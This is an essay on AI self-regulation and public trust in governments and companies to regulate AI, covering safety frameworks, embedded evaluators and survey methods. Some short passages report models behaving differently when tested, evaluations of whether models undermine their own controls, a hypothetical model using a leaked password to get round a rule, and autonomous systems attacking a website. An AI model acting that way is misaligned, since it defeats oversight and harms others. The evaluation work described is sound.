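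A company that breaks its own framework mainly risks bad press and angry employees. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not release it until August. Nobody could fine it for the delay. California's SB 53 has since required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to a million dollars if they don't. But a developer can still withdraw a promise before breaking it, without a fine, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

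### Promises that depend on rivals

Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards that the policy required for each level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It withdrew this promise, its best known, in February 2026. Under the new version, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework", the company instead publishes a roadmap of safety work and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

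Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason. According to PC Gamer, he saw no sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite adds that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to change key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admits that readers could easily think it promised unconditionally to pause, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

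Kaplan reasonably argues that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and four careless ones carry on, but every AI company can make the same argument about its competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The strictness of some rules at both companies therefore depends partly on what the least careful competitor does.

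Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some of the changes made it stricter, such as giving the trust new powers over outside reviews, but readers have to check a version's date to know what Anthropic has promised.

Microsoft has drafted rules for how its models should behave, rather than for when it may release them. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes the draft, which Microsoft published in September. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Suppose a model has to book a meeting room, but the only free one requires a manager's password, which somebody has left in a shared file. Under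 the code, the model should report that it could not book the room.

Outsiders can check a rule like this fairly easily once the model is on the market, by setting up such situations and watching what the model does. They will have to wait, because Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. If a model then breaks the code, its users have no right to compensation under the code alone.

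### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A dangerous model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy of the model. And a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo does this kind of work as a business, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but a recent case supports it. In the summer of 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The problem arose long before outsiders would have tested a finished model.

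In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Both companies have signed a White House accord on advanced AI, in which developers pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

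Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started work. Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Apollo has published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

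| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Similar to an employee's; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Limited to agreed areas; free conversation only with approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
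| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories, and METR may criticise the removals | Public reports; Apollo may explain the limits of its work | OpenAI can request removals; no results on models that only OpenAI uses internally |

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access is not "employee-like". Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. The public will not learn about anything alarming that Transluce finds in a model OpenAI has not released.

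Critics quickly compared OpenAI's programme with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies in the same article that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

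METR's first results from Anthropic give some idea of how useful such access is. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version of the report, the company called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR had read that version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

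Without METR, the public would have known only Anthropic's more comfortable wording. But readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. The company had the right to remove anything non-public from that assessment, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October.

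Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) issued two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report because it expected the company to revise the public text.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR is small, shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and by its own account has some staff with strong social ties to such employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges also objects to comparing METR with a bank supervisor, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. This last point seems the most serious, since METR could hire more people and move offices but cannot give itself legal powers. Still, METR published a finding that Anthropic had not volunteered, so it does provide some check.

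### How researchers have scored the companies

Several groups have tried to measure whether AI companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight promises that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. The researchers broke each promise into specific actions and searched public sources for evidence that the companies had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average score was 52 percent overall but only 17 percent for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero.

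A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its model weights well without disclosing it, so the low security score probably exaggerates the neglect. But the companies had made a public promise, and without public evidence people can't tell whether they kept it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) instead graded the text of the promises, scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management in dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies did not quantify how much risk they would accept, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52 percent. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods, so this is a hard standard for an industry whose first framework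 dates from 2023. Vague promises are also easier to keep, so the vagueness that lowers a company's score here could raise its score in the first study.

The Future of Life Institute based its AI Safety Index on its questionnaire and public documents. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies on the American school scale. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta each got a D. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. The grades depend on the panel's opinions, and the institute is hardly neutral about AI companies, but the order at the top is similar to that in other rankings. All of these scores date from before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before the first embedded evaluators arrived.

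### Should companies write the rules at all?

AI companies' expertise is a real argument for self-regulation. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it further to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it by doing the same. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment or staff for such an experiment, and a ministry could have ordered it but would have struggled to run it. OpenAI therefore asked outside experts to check its method rather than repeat the work, and it changed the method after their comments.

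Self-regulation can also be fast. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and one of them, METR, was at work by mid-October. The EU's standards bodies took more than three years to finish their first AI standard.

Voluntary rules can cross borders more easily than laws, but they bind only the companies that choose to adopt them. A company can apply its framework wherever it sells its model, whereas a Californian law has limited force in Seoul. The twelve companies that METR compared include Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Cohere from Canada. None of them is Chinese, although three Chinese companies made the Seoul promise.

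The main objection to self-regulation is that a company loses money if it judges its own model too dangerous to sell. Even honest staff may read an unclear test result as reassuring just before a launch. Competition adds to this pressure, and the penalties are too small or too easy to avoid to offset it. A government can run its own voluntary tests, but secrecy can limit those too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House withheld key documents about its voluntary testing scheme from a nonprofit, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

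Some company leaders have concluded that they need binding law, though earlier support for it has not always lasted. Altman suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Amodei's more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan follows from Kaplan's argument about competitors, since a law can slow all the companies at once if none can risk slowing down alone.

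David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is fair in general, because established companies often like rules that they can afford and newcomers cannot. Anthropic already has risk reports and embedded evaluators, so making them compulsory would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has neither. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. Congress could accept the waiting period and be more skeptical of the requirements for reports and evaluators.

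### How much confidence the public has in companies

Public confidence in AI companies varies widely between countries. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how much confidence they had in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. In emerging economies, 84 percent had at least moderate confidence, compared with 64 percent in advanced economies. The figure was above 90 percent in China, Nigeria and India, and 46 percent in New Zealand.

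These percentages seem to overstate people's enthusiasm, because "at least moderate" includes everyone whose confidence is only moderate. The online samples probably also raise the figures for Nigeria and India. People in different countries may have different companies in mind when they answer. Someone in Shenzhen may think of Tencent, which is based there and answers to the Chinese government, while someone in Auckland probably thinks of American firms that New Zealand's parliament can do little about. The question also does not mention safety frameworks, so people can answer it without having heard of one.

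American surveys that worded the question differently found less confidence. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew, 2025) found that 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55 percent of the AI experts surveyed. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 31 percent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21 percent two years earlier.

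On Ipsos's narrower question about personal data, trust moved the other way for a time. The average share of people across its countries who trusted that companies using AI would protect their data fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2024. The newest polls do not suggest a great recovery in the West. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that surveys in Europe and the United States found distrust of both AI and the executives who promote it. A month later, Diego-Rosell found high levels of worry about AI in Western countries, even though optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries overall.

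## How far do people trust their own government to regulate AI?

In most countries, more people trust their own government to regulate AI than distrust it. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 55 percent trust their country to regulate AI effectively and 32 percent do not. Trust was highest in India, at 89 percent, and lowest in Greece, at 22 percent.

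The Pew Research Center's full results show that distrust outweighs trust in only five of the 25 countries: Greece, Italy, the United States, Brazil and Argentina. The strength of trust also varies. In India 71 percent have "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI, while in Germany 22 percent have "a lot" and 48 percent have "some". Countries with low trust also differ in how many people are undecided. In Greece 73 percent distrust their country and 5 percent are unsure, while in Japan 41 percent trust theirs, 39 percent distrust it and 21 percent are unsure.

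In spring 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports that on average 54 percent said they did. Trust was highest in Singapore at 81 percent, followed by Indonesia at 76, Malaysia at 73 and Thailand at 70. It was lowest in the United States at 31 percent, just below Japan and Hungary.

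When people say whether they trust their government to regulate AI, they may be thinking of AI or just of their government, so general trust in government is a useful comparison. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asks people to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10, and counts 6 or more as trust. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that trust averaged 40 percent in late 2025, with a trusting majority in only eight of 38 countries. In Greece, 24 percent trusted the government, down from 32 percent two years earlier, according to the Greek news site ot.gr (2026). The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* lists several other countries and gives a figure of 27 percent for the United States, from the nonprofit's own 2026 survey, which used the same wording.

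All figures in the table are percentages. A dash means the survey did not cover the country. The ranges in the last column follow from the OECD's ranking.

| Country | Pew 2025: trust | Pew 2025: distrust | Pew 2025: not sure | Ipsos 2025: trust | OECD 2025: trust in government generally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 4 | 3 | 65 | – |
| Indonesia | 74 | 16 | 10 | 76 | – |
| Israel | 72 | 19 | 7 | – | – |
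| Germany | 70 | 20 | 10 | 49 | under 50 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 21 | 11 | 48 | under 50 |
| Australia | 65 | 32 | 3 | 46 | 50–57 |
| Canada | 64 | 23 | 13 | 40 | 50 |
| South Africa | 64 | 24 | 12 | 55 | – |
| Turkey | 60 | 27 | 12 | 48 | – |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 30 | 13 | 39 | under 50 |
| Hungary | 56 | 33 | 10 | 33 | – |
| South Korea | 55 | 29 | 15 | 46 | 50–57 |
| Spain | 55 | 35 | 10 | 55 | under 50 |
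| Sweden | 55 | 29 | 16 | 46 | under 50 |
| Kenya | 54 | 28 | 18 | – | – |
| Poland | 53 | 34 | 12 | 61 | under 50 |
| Mexico | 50 | 37 | 12 | 67 | 53 |
| France | 47 | 45 | 8 | 42 | under 50 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 37 | 15 | – | – |
| United States | 44 | 47 | 9 | 31 | 27 (Partnership, 2026) |
| Japan | 41 | 39 | 21 | 32 | under 50 |
| Italy | 37 | 48 | 15 | 50 | under 50 |
| Brazil | 36 | 45 | 19 | 48 | under 50 |
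| Argentina | 33 | 43 | 23 | 61 | – |
| Greece | 22 | 73 | 5 | – | 24 |
| Singapore | – | – | – | 81 | – |
| Malaysia | – | – | – | 73 | – |
| Thailand | – | – | – | 70 | – |
| Chile | – | – | – | 67 | 26 |
| Colombia | – | – | – | 66 | under 50 |
| Peru | – | – | – | 61 | under 40 |
| Switzerland | – | – | – | 55 | 62 |
| Belgium | – | – | – | 49 | under 50 |
| Ireland | – | – | – | 49 | under 50 |

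### Is the answer about AI or about the government?

In Greece, trust in the country to regulate AI seems to reflect trust in the government generally, at 22 and 24 percent respectively. In Chile, only 26 percent trust the national government, but 67 percent told Ipsos that they trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. Ipsos ran both Chilean surveys online, about half a year apart, so a difference in samples is unlikely to explain the 41-point gap. Either Chileans trust their government more on AI than they do in general, or the form of the question greatly affects the answers.

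The answer options affect the measured levels of trust. The OECD's scale has a neutral midpoint, which 15 percent of people choose on average, while Pew offers only degrees of trust and distrust, plus "not sure". If everyone who chose the midpoint counted as trusting, the OECD average would rise from 40 to 55 percent, the same as Pew's median. Pew's higher figure therefore doesn't show that people trust their governments more with AI than with other things.

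Better evidence comes from asking the same people about both their trust in government and their views on AI. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) does this for a related subject, the government's own use of AI. Respondents rated their confidence in six good outcomes, such as lower costs, protection of personal data and fair treatment. On average, 35 percent were confident of none of them. People who trusted their government were more optimistic, but high-trust countries were not reliably more optimistic than low-trust ones. In Norway and Iceland, which are among the three most trusting countries in the OECD's survey, more than 40 percent were confident of none of the six outcomes.

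Both findings can be true because a trusting Norwegian may be more hopeful than a suspicious neighbour and still less hopeful than a trusting Korean. If trust in regulation works the same way, general trust helps predict which people within a country will trust the state with AI, but it is a poor guide to how countries rank. Pew's finding that supporters of the governing party are usually more trusting also fits this pattern.

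In recent polls, Americans' trust in the government to regulate AI has fallen along with their general trust in it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI. In August 2024, Pew had found 62 percent with little or no confidence on a similar question. Distrust of companies was 59 percent both times. General trust in the federal government fell from 33 percent in the Partnership's 2025 survey to 27 percent in 2026. Americans may simply be losing trust in the federal government overall, though a few polls are not enough to establish that.

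### Why Pew and Ipsos disagree

Pew and Ipsos find almost the same level of trust in the typical country, 55 and 54 percent, but they rank countries very differently. Across the 21 countries that both surveyed, the rank correlation is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Argentina is last of the 21 in Pew's survey but ties for fourth in Ipsos's, while Canada ties for sixth in Pew's and is 17th in Ipsos's.

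The wording ("effectively" or "responsibly") cannot alone explain why the two surveys differ. Ipsos, which asked about "responsibly", found less trust in 14 of the countries but more in six, and the surveys agree on Spain. If "responsibly" were just a harder test, Ipsos would have found less trust in all of them.

Naming the government instead of the country probably explains many of the lower figures. Trust is 18 to 24 points lower in the Ipsos survey in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and the United Kingdom. In Germany, for example, Olaf Scholz's government had lost an election and was waiting to be replaced during the Ipsos interviews in March and April 2025. A German could reasonably have trusted "Germany" to regulate AI over the coming years but expected nothing from that cabinet.

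Pew's surveys of Americans show a similar difference. In March 2025, 47 percent distrusted "the United States" to regulate AI effectively, while seven months earlier 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to do so. But the country had changed presidents in between, and the later survey let people say they were not sure.

Some people's habit of agreeing with the statements they are given is a likely reason for the gaps in the other direction. Ipsos finds 28 points more trust than Pew in Argentina, 17 more in Mexico and 12 more in Brazil, and survey researchers have often found this habit to be stronger in Latin America than in northern Europe. It would also help explain the strange result in Chile. Ipsos could measure the effect by giving half of its respondents the opposite statement, "I do not trust the government to regulate AI responsibly". If 67 percent of Chileans agreed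 with the original and 50 percent agreed with its opposite, the 67 percent would be weak evidence of trust.

Pew's survey does not ask people to agree with a statement, and its respondents trust some countries more than others. For example, 79 percent of Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI, while 46 percent trusted Nigeria.

Online panels are also biased. Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne researchers still found differences between countries after adjusting for age and education. That is somewhat reassuring, but the adjustment assumes that a farmer with little schooling who has joined an online panel thinks like one who has never been online.

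Pew reaches more people who are offline, but this creates another difficulty because many of them know nothing about AI. In India, 35 percent had heard or read nothing about it, and another 19 percent gave no answer. Yet 89 percent trusted India to regulate it, so at least 43 percent of all Indian respondents must have trusted their country to regulate AI even though they had heard nothing about it or did not say whether they had. The share who had heard nothing was even higher in Kenya, at 49 percent, and in Indonesia, at 43 percent.

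People often answer survey questions about things they know little or nothing about. In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed around Cincinnati gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Similarly, an Indian villager who has just heard Pew's one-sentence definition of AI probably answers from a general feeling about India. That feeling matters politically, but it is not a judgement of India's AI guidelines. Kenyans seem to have been more hesitant, as 18 percent said they were not sure, compared with 3 percent of Indians.

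### Stated trust under authoritarian rule

A person in China who distrusts the government has good reason to hide it from a pollster. Researchers have tried to get around this with list experiments, which let people answer honestly without revealing their individual views. Nicholson and Huang ran one with 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018 (*Making the List*, 2022).

One group saw a list of four items: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. They reported how many they trusted, without saying which. Another group saw the same list with "the central government" added. Because people were assigned to the lists at random, both groups should trust about the same number of the shared items. Suppose the average answer is 2.10 for the short list and 2.87 for the long one. The difference of 0.77 must come from the extra item, so about 77 percent of people trust the central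 government.

Respondents give the number of items they trust, which reveals their view of the government only if they trust all five or none. Including drug users, whom few people trust, and neighbours, whom most people trust, makes those answers less likely.

The researchers also ask the question directly and compare the results. In percent, the main experiments in China found:

| Study | Date and method | Opinion | Direct question | List experiment |
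|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 2012–13, face to face, national sample | Trusts the central government | 92 | 88 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Trusts the central government | 90 | 77 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Trusts the local government | 72 | 67 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Supports ending the president's term limit | 60 | 37 |
| Carter and colleagues | 2020, online | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94 | 65–70 |
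| Carter and colleagues | 2020, online | Government works for the people | 91 | about 65 |
| Carter and colleagues | 2020, online | China's system of government is the best | 86 | just over 50 |

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports the 2020 experiments, which surveyed about 2,000 people in June and another 2,000 in November. Direct questions overstated support by an average of 28.5 points. The list experiments indicated that fear of the consequences kept nearly 40 percent from protesting, but only 8 percent of those unwilling to protest gave that reason when asked directly. Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found gaps of 16 to 22 points on four other measures of support.

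The results differ a lot, and the small gap in Tang's study has two plausible explanations. Carter and colleagues argue that Tang's respondents did not feel anonymous. Others could check some of the items, such as attending a sports match every week, and interviewers in such surveys have seen people count the items on their fingers. The samples may also matter. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and online samples overrepresent the wealthy, urban and young.

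List experiments have weaknesses too. They are imprecise because the result is the difference between two uncertain averages. The 95 percent confidence interval around Nicholson and Huang's 77 percent runs from 56 to 97, so it includes the 90 percent from the direct question. Careless answers also distort the result. A person who picks a number at random will average 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, which pulls the estimate towards 50 percent. If true support were 90 percent, inattention would therefore look like hidden opposition. But Carter and colleagues got similar results after removing respondents who seemed inattentive, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of their gap.

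Fear may not be the only reason people overstate their trust. Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adapt their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. They still conclude that majority trust in the central government is largely genuine. Carter and colleagues consider even their own lower figures an upper limit, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust list-based questions either. They want researchers to stop measuring political opinion in China with direct questions.

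Neither team asked about AI. Asking whether a ministry can supervise chatbots is less sensitive than asking whether Xi should lead the country, and the gap of only 5 points for local government suggests that people hide less when less is at stake. If 90 percent of people in a Chinese survey said they trusted the government to regulate AI, the experiments suggest that the true figure could be anywhere from about 60 to 85 percent. Chinese confidence in big technology companies, which was above 90 percent in the Melbourne study, calls for some of the same caution because those companies answer to the state.

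China is also an extreme case. A similar experiment in Russia put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, compared with 87 percent when people were asked directly. A review of 21 studies, which Carter and colleagues cite, found that people overstate support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14 percentage points.

### Which rankings hold up

India and Indonesia are among the top three of the 21 shared countries in both surveys, and Japan and the United States are among the bottom five in both. The surveys used such different questions and samples that they are unlikely to agree on all four countries by chance, so these positions are fairly reliable. India's exact level of trust is uncertain because the surveys differ by 24 points and so many respondents know little about AI.

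Greece's last place in the Pew survey also looks reliable. Greece is 11 points behind the next-lowest country, very few respondents were unsure, and the OECD, using a different method, found similarly low trust in the government.

Singapore's first place comes from the Ipsos survey alone, and its 81 percent may overstate trust. The country holds elections but restricts the press and protest, so some people may hold back criticism of the government. Subtracting 14 points, the typical overstatement in authoritarian regimes, would still leave 67 percent, more than in any European country in the survey and over twice the American figure.

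Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI can fairly be described as among the lowest in the world, but not as the lowest. The United States is last in the AI Index chart at 31 percent, practically level with Japan at 32 and Hungary at 33, since samples of this size have a margin of error of at least three points. In Pew's survey, trust is lower in five countries than in the United States.

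Most countries' positions in the middle of the rankings are unreliable, as are those of Argentina, Mexico, Italy, Canada and Hungary. This also weakens the popular claim that people in emerging economies trust their governments with AI more than people in rich ones do. Ipsos's figures broadly support that claim, but according to Pew, Germans, Dutch people and Australians trust their countries to regulate AI more than Argentines, Brazilians, Mexicans and Nigerians trust theirs.

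## Would people rather have governments or companies write the rules?

When a survey lets people choose more than one way to regulate AI, most choose several. Gillespie and colleagues asked people in 47 countries who should regulate AI and had them judge five options separately. International law had the most support (76 percent), followed by co-regulation by industry, government and regulators (71 percent), the national government or existing regulators (69 percent), the industry that develops or uses AI (65 percent), and a dedicated, independent AI regulator (64 percent).

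These shares add up to 345 percent, so people agreed with about three and a half of the five options on average. At least 34 percent must have wanted both the government and the industry to regulate AI, because 69 and 65 add up to 134. These views are compatible, since companies could write the everyday rules and the government the rules for dangerous uses. But we can't tell from these answers whose rule people would want to keep if the two clashed.

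These percentages also hide how strongly people feel. Renata, the retired school secretary who wants a strict law, might "strongly agree" that the government should regulate AI and "somewhat agree" that companies should, because she doesn't want them to be careless. Both answers count as agreement, so she adds as much to the 65 percent for companies as to the 69 percent for government.

Some respondents probably agreed with whatever they read, since more of them wanted international law to regulate AI (76 percent) than said that AI needs regulation at all (70 percent). Most also had little to compare the options with, as 83 percent knew of no AI law or policy in their own country.

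Americans gave similarly overlapping answers in a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 54 percent wanted the government to make the rules and 53 percent wanted companies to agree on a shared set. Only 16 percent thought each company should be allowed to make its own. That last option largely fits the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have written for themselves. Many people who favor industry rules may therefore want something stricter than what the industry mostly has now.

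### How the experiment forced a choice

To find out what people would give up, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, with the topics in random order. A short text before each topic described benefits and risks. The one on policing, for example, mentioned efficiency and security as well as bias and privacy violations.

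Every proposal had three features, and each feature had two versions. One possible pair looks like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | technology firms | government authorities |
| Where it would apply | national level | international level |

People picked the proposal they preferred and then rated both from 1 to 7. Neither proposal here has the government writing safety rules. If someone who wants that picks Proposal 1, safety probably matters more to her than who writes the rules, although the third feature may also have influenced her choice.

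The experiment produced about 128,000 choices. A computer combined the features of the proposals at random, so government proposals were about safety as often as company proposals were. If people chose government proposals more often, it must have been because of the government.

The measure for this is the marginal mean, the average share of times people chose a proposal with a given feature. Suppose the experiment had only five pairs. Three pit a government proposal against a company proposal, and the government proposal wins two of them. The fourth pair has two government proposals and the fifth has two company proposals, so one of each kind wins whatever people choose. People therefore chose three of the five government proposals and two of the five company proposals. The marginal means are 60 percent for government and 40 percent for companies, a government lead of 20 points. If nobody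 cared who wrote the rules, both would be about 50 percent.

Both proposals in the fourth pair had the same rule-maker, as did both in the fifth, so that rule-maker won once and lost once whichever proposal people chose. These pairs pull the result towards 50 percent. The government won two of the three pairs in which it faced companies, or 67 percent, but its marginal mean is only 60 percent. The same thing happened in the real experiment, where both proposals had the same version of any given feature in about 43 percent of pairs.

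### What people chose

Safety mattered most to people, who chose about 56 percent of the proposals meant to strengthen safety and 44 percent of those meant to strengthen innovation. They preferred government to companies as the rule-writer by just under 3 points, compared with the 12-point gap between safety and innovation. These results mean that when the two proposals in a pair differed on one of these features, people chose safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time and government over companies between 52 and 53 percent of the time.

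The ratings were even closer. Even the least popular combination, national rules that companies write to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5 on the seven-point scale, slightly above the neutral 4. This fits the Melbourne results quite well. People accept rules from almost any source, and when they have to choose, they care more about the purpose of the rules than about who writes them.

The seven countries differ a lot, however. The table shows governments' lead over companies in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred companies, and an asterisk marks a lead too small to distinguish from chance. The last column lists each country's main approach to AI law.

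| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | Approach to AI law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | No general AI law; existing regulators apply principles |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | EU AI Act, with most high-risk duties postponed |
| United States | 17 | 3 | No general federal law; laws in some states |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | No AI law; draft policy withdrawn |
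| Brazil | 9 | −3 | European-style bill not yet passed |
| India | 3* | 2* | Mostly soft law |
| China | 1* | 10 | Binding rules for particular services |

China accounts for about half of the government's overall lead. Without it, the average lead in the other six countries is only 1.6 points. Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to choose against the government in a survey, although picking one of two hypothetical proposals exposes them less than telling an interviewer that they distrust the state. On safety, China instead pulls the average down. Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries prefer safety to innovation, but in China and India that preference is too weak to be sure of.

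Respondents in South Africa lean towards having companies write the rules about as much as those in Brazil do, but the South African estimate is less precise. In both countries, this preference appears only in answers to the workplace questions.

The topic also made a difference across all seven countries. Government led companies by almost 5 points on policing and by more than 3 on warfare, but by only about half a point on the workplace, which is no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private rules at work because companies are the ones using AI there. The police and the army belong to the state, so many people would find it strange for a software company to write the rules for either. Safety, in contrast, led by 12 to 14 points on all three topics. The experiment did not cover chatbots or other consumer products, so it doesn't show who people would want to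 write the rules for the pharmacy's health chatbot.

Here too, trusting an institution was different from wanting it to write the rules. In most of the seven countries, people had more confidence in technology companies than in their government. Yet even people with high confidence in these companies slightly preferred government rules.

### How firm is the preference for government?

About 39 percent of the participants failed an attention check. It looked like a question about news sources but included an instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The failure rate ranged from 29 percent in South Africa to 53 percent in India.

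This is probably less serious than it sounds. If everyone who failed had clicked at random, the leads among the remaining people would be more than one and a half times as large as in the full sample, but they were only slightly larger. Many people who skimmed a long question about the news must therefore have read the short proposals, and the answers of those who did not mostly added noise rather than bias.

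The order of topics is a bigger problem. The government's lead was 4 points larger on the second topic a person saw than on the first, and 3 points larger on the third. Since the average lead was just under 3 points, the lead on the first topic must have been only about half a point. People had almost no preference between government and companies when they first had to choose, and developed one on later topics. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

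Two explanations are plausible. People may have looked only at safety at first and noticed the other features after a few rounds. Their later choices would then be more considered, and the preference for government would be real. Alternatively, the texts about surveillance and attack drones may have made people warier of companies on whatever topic came next. Government's lead would then partly reflect what they had just read, which would suggest that the preference is fairly easy to create.

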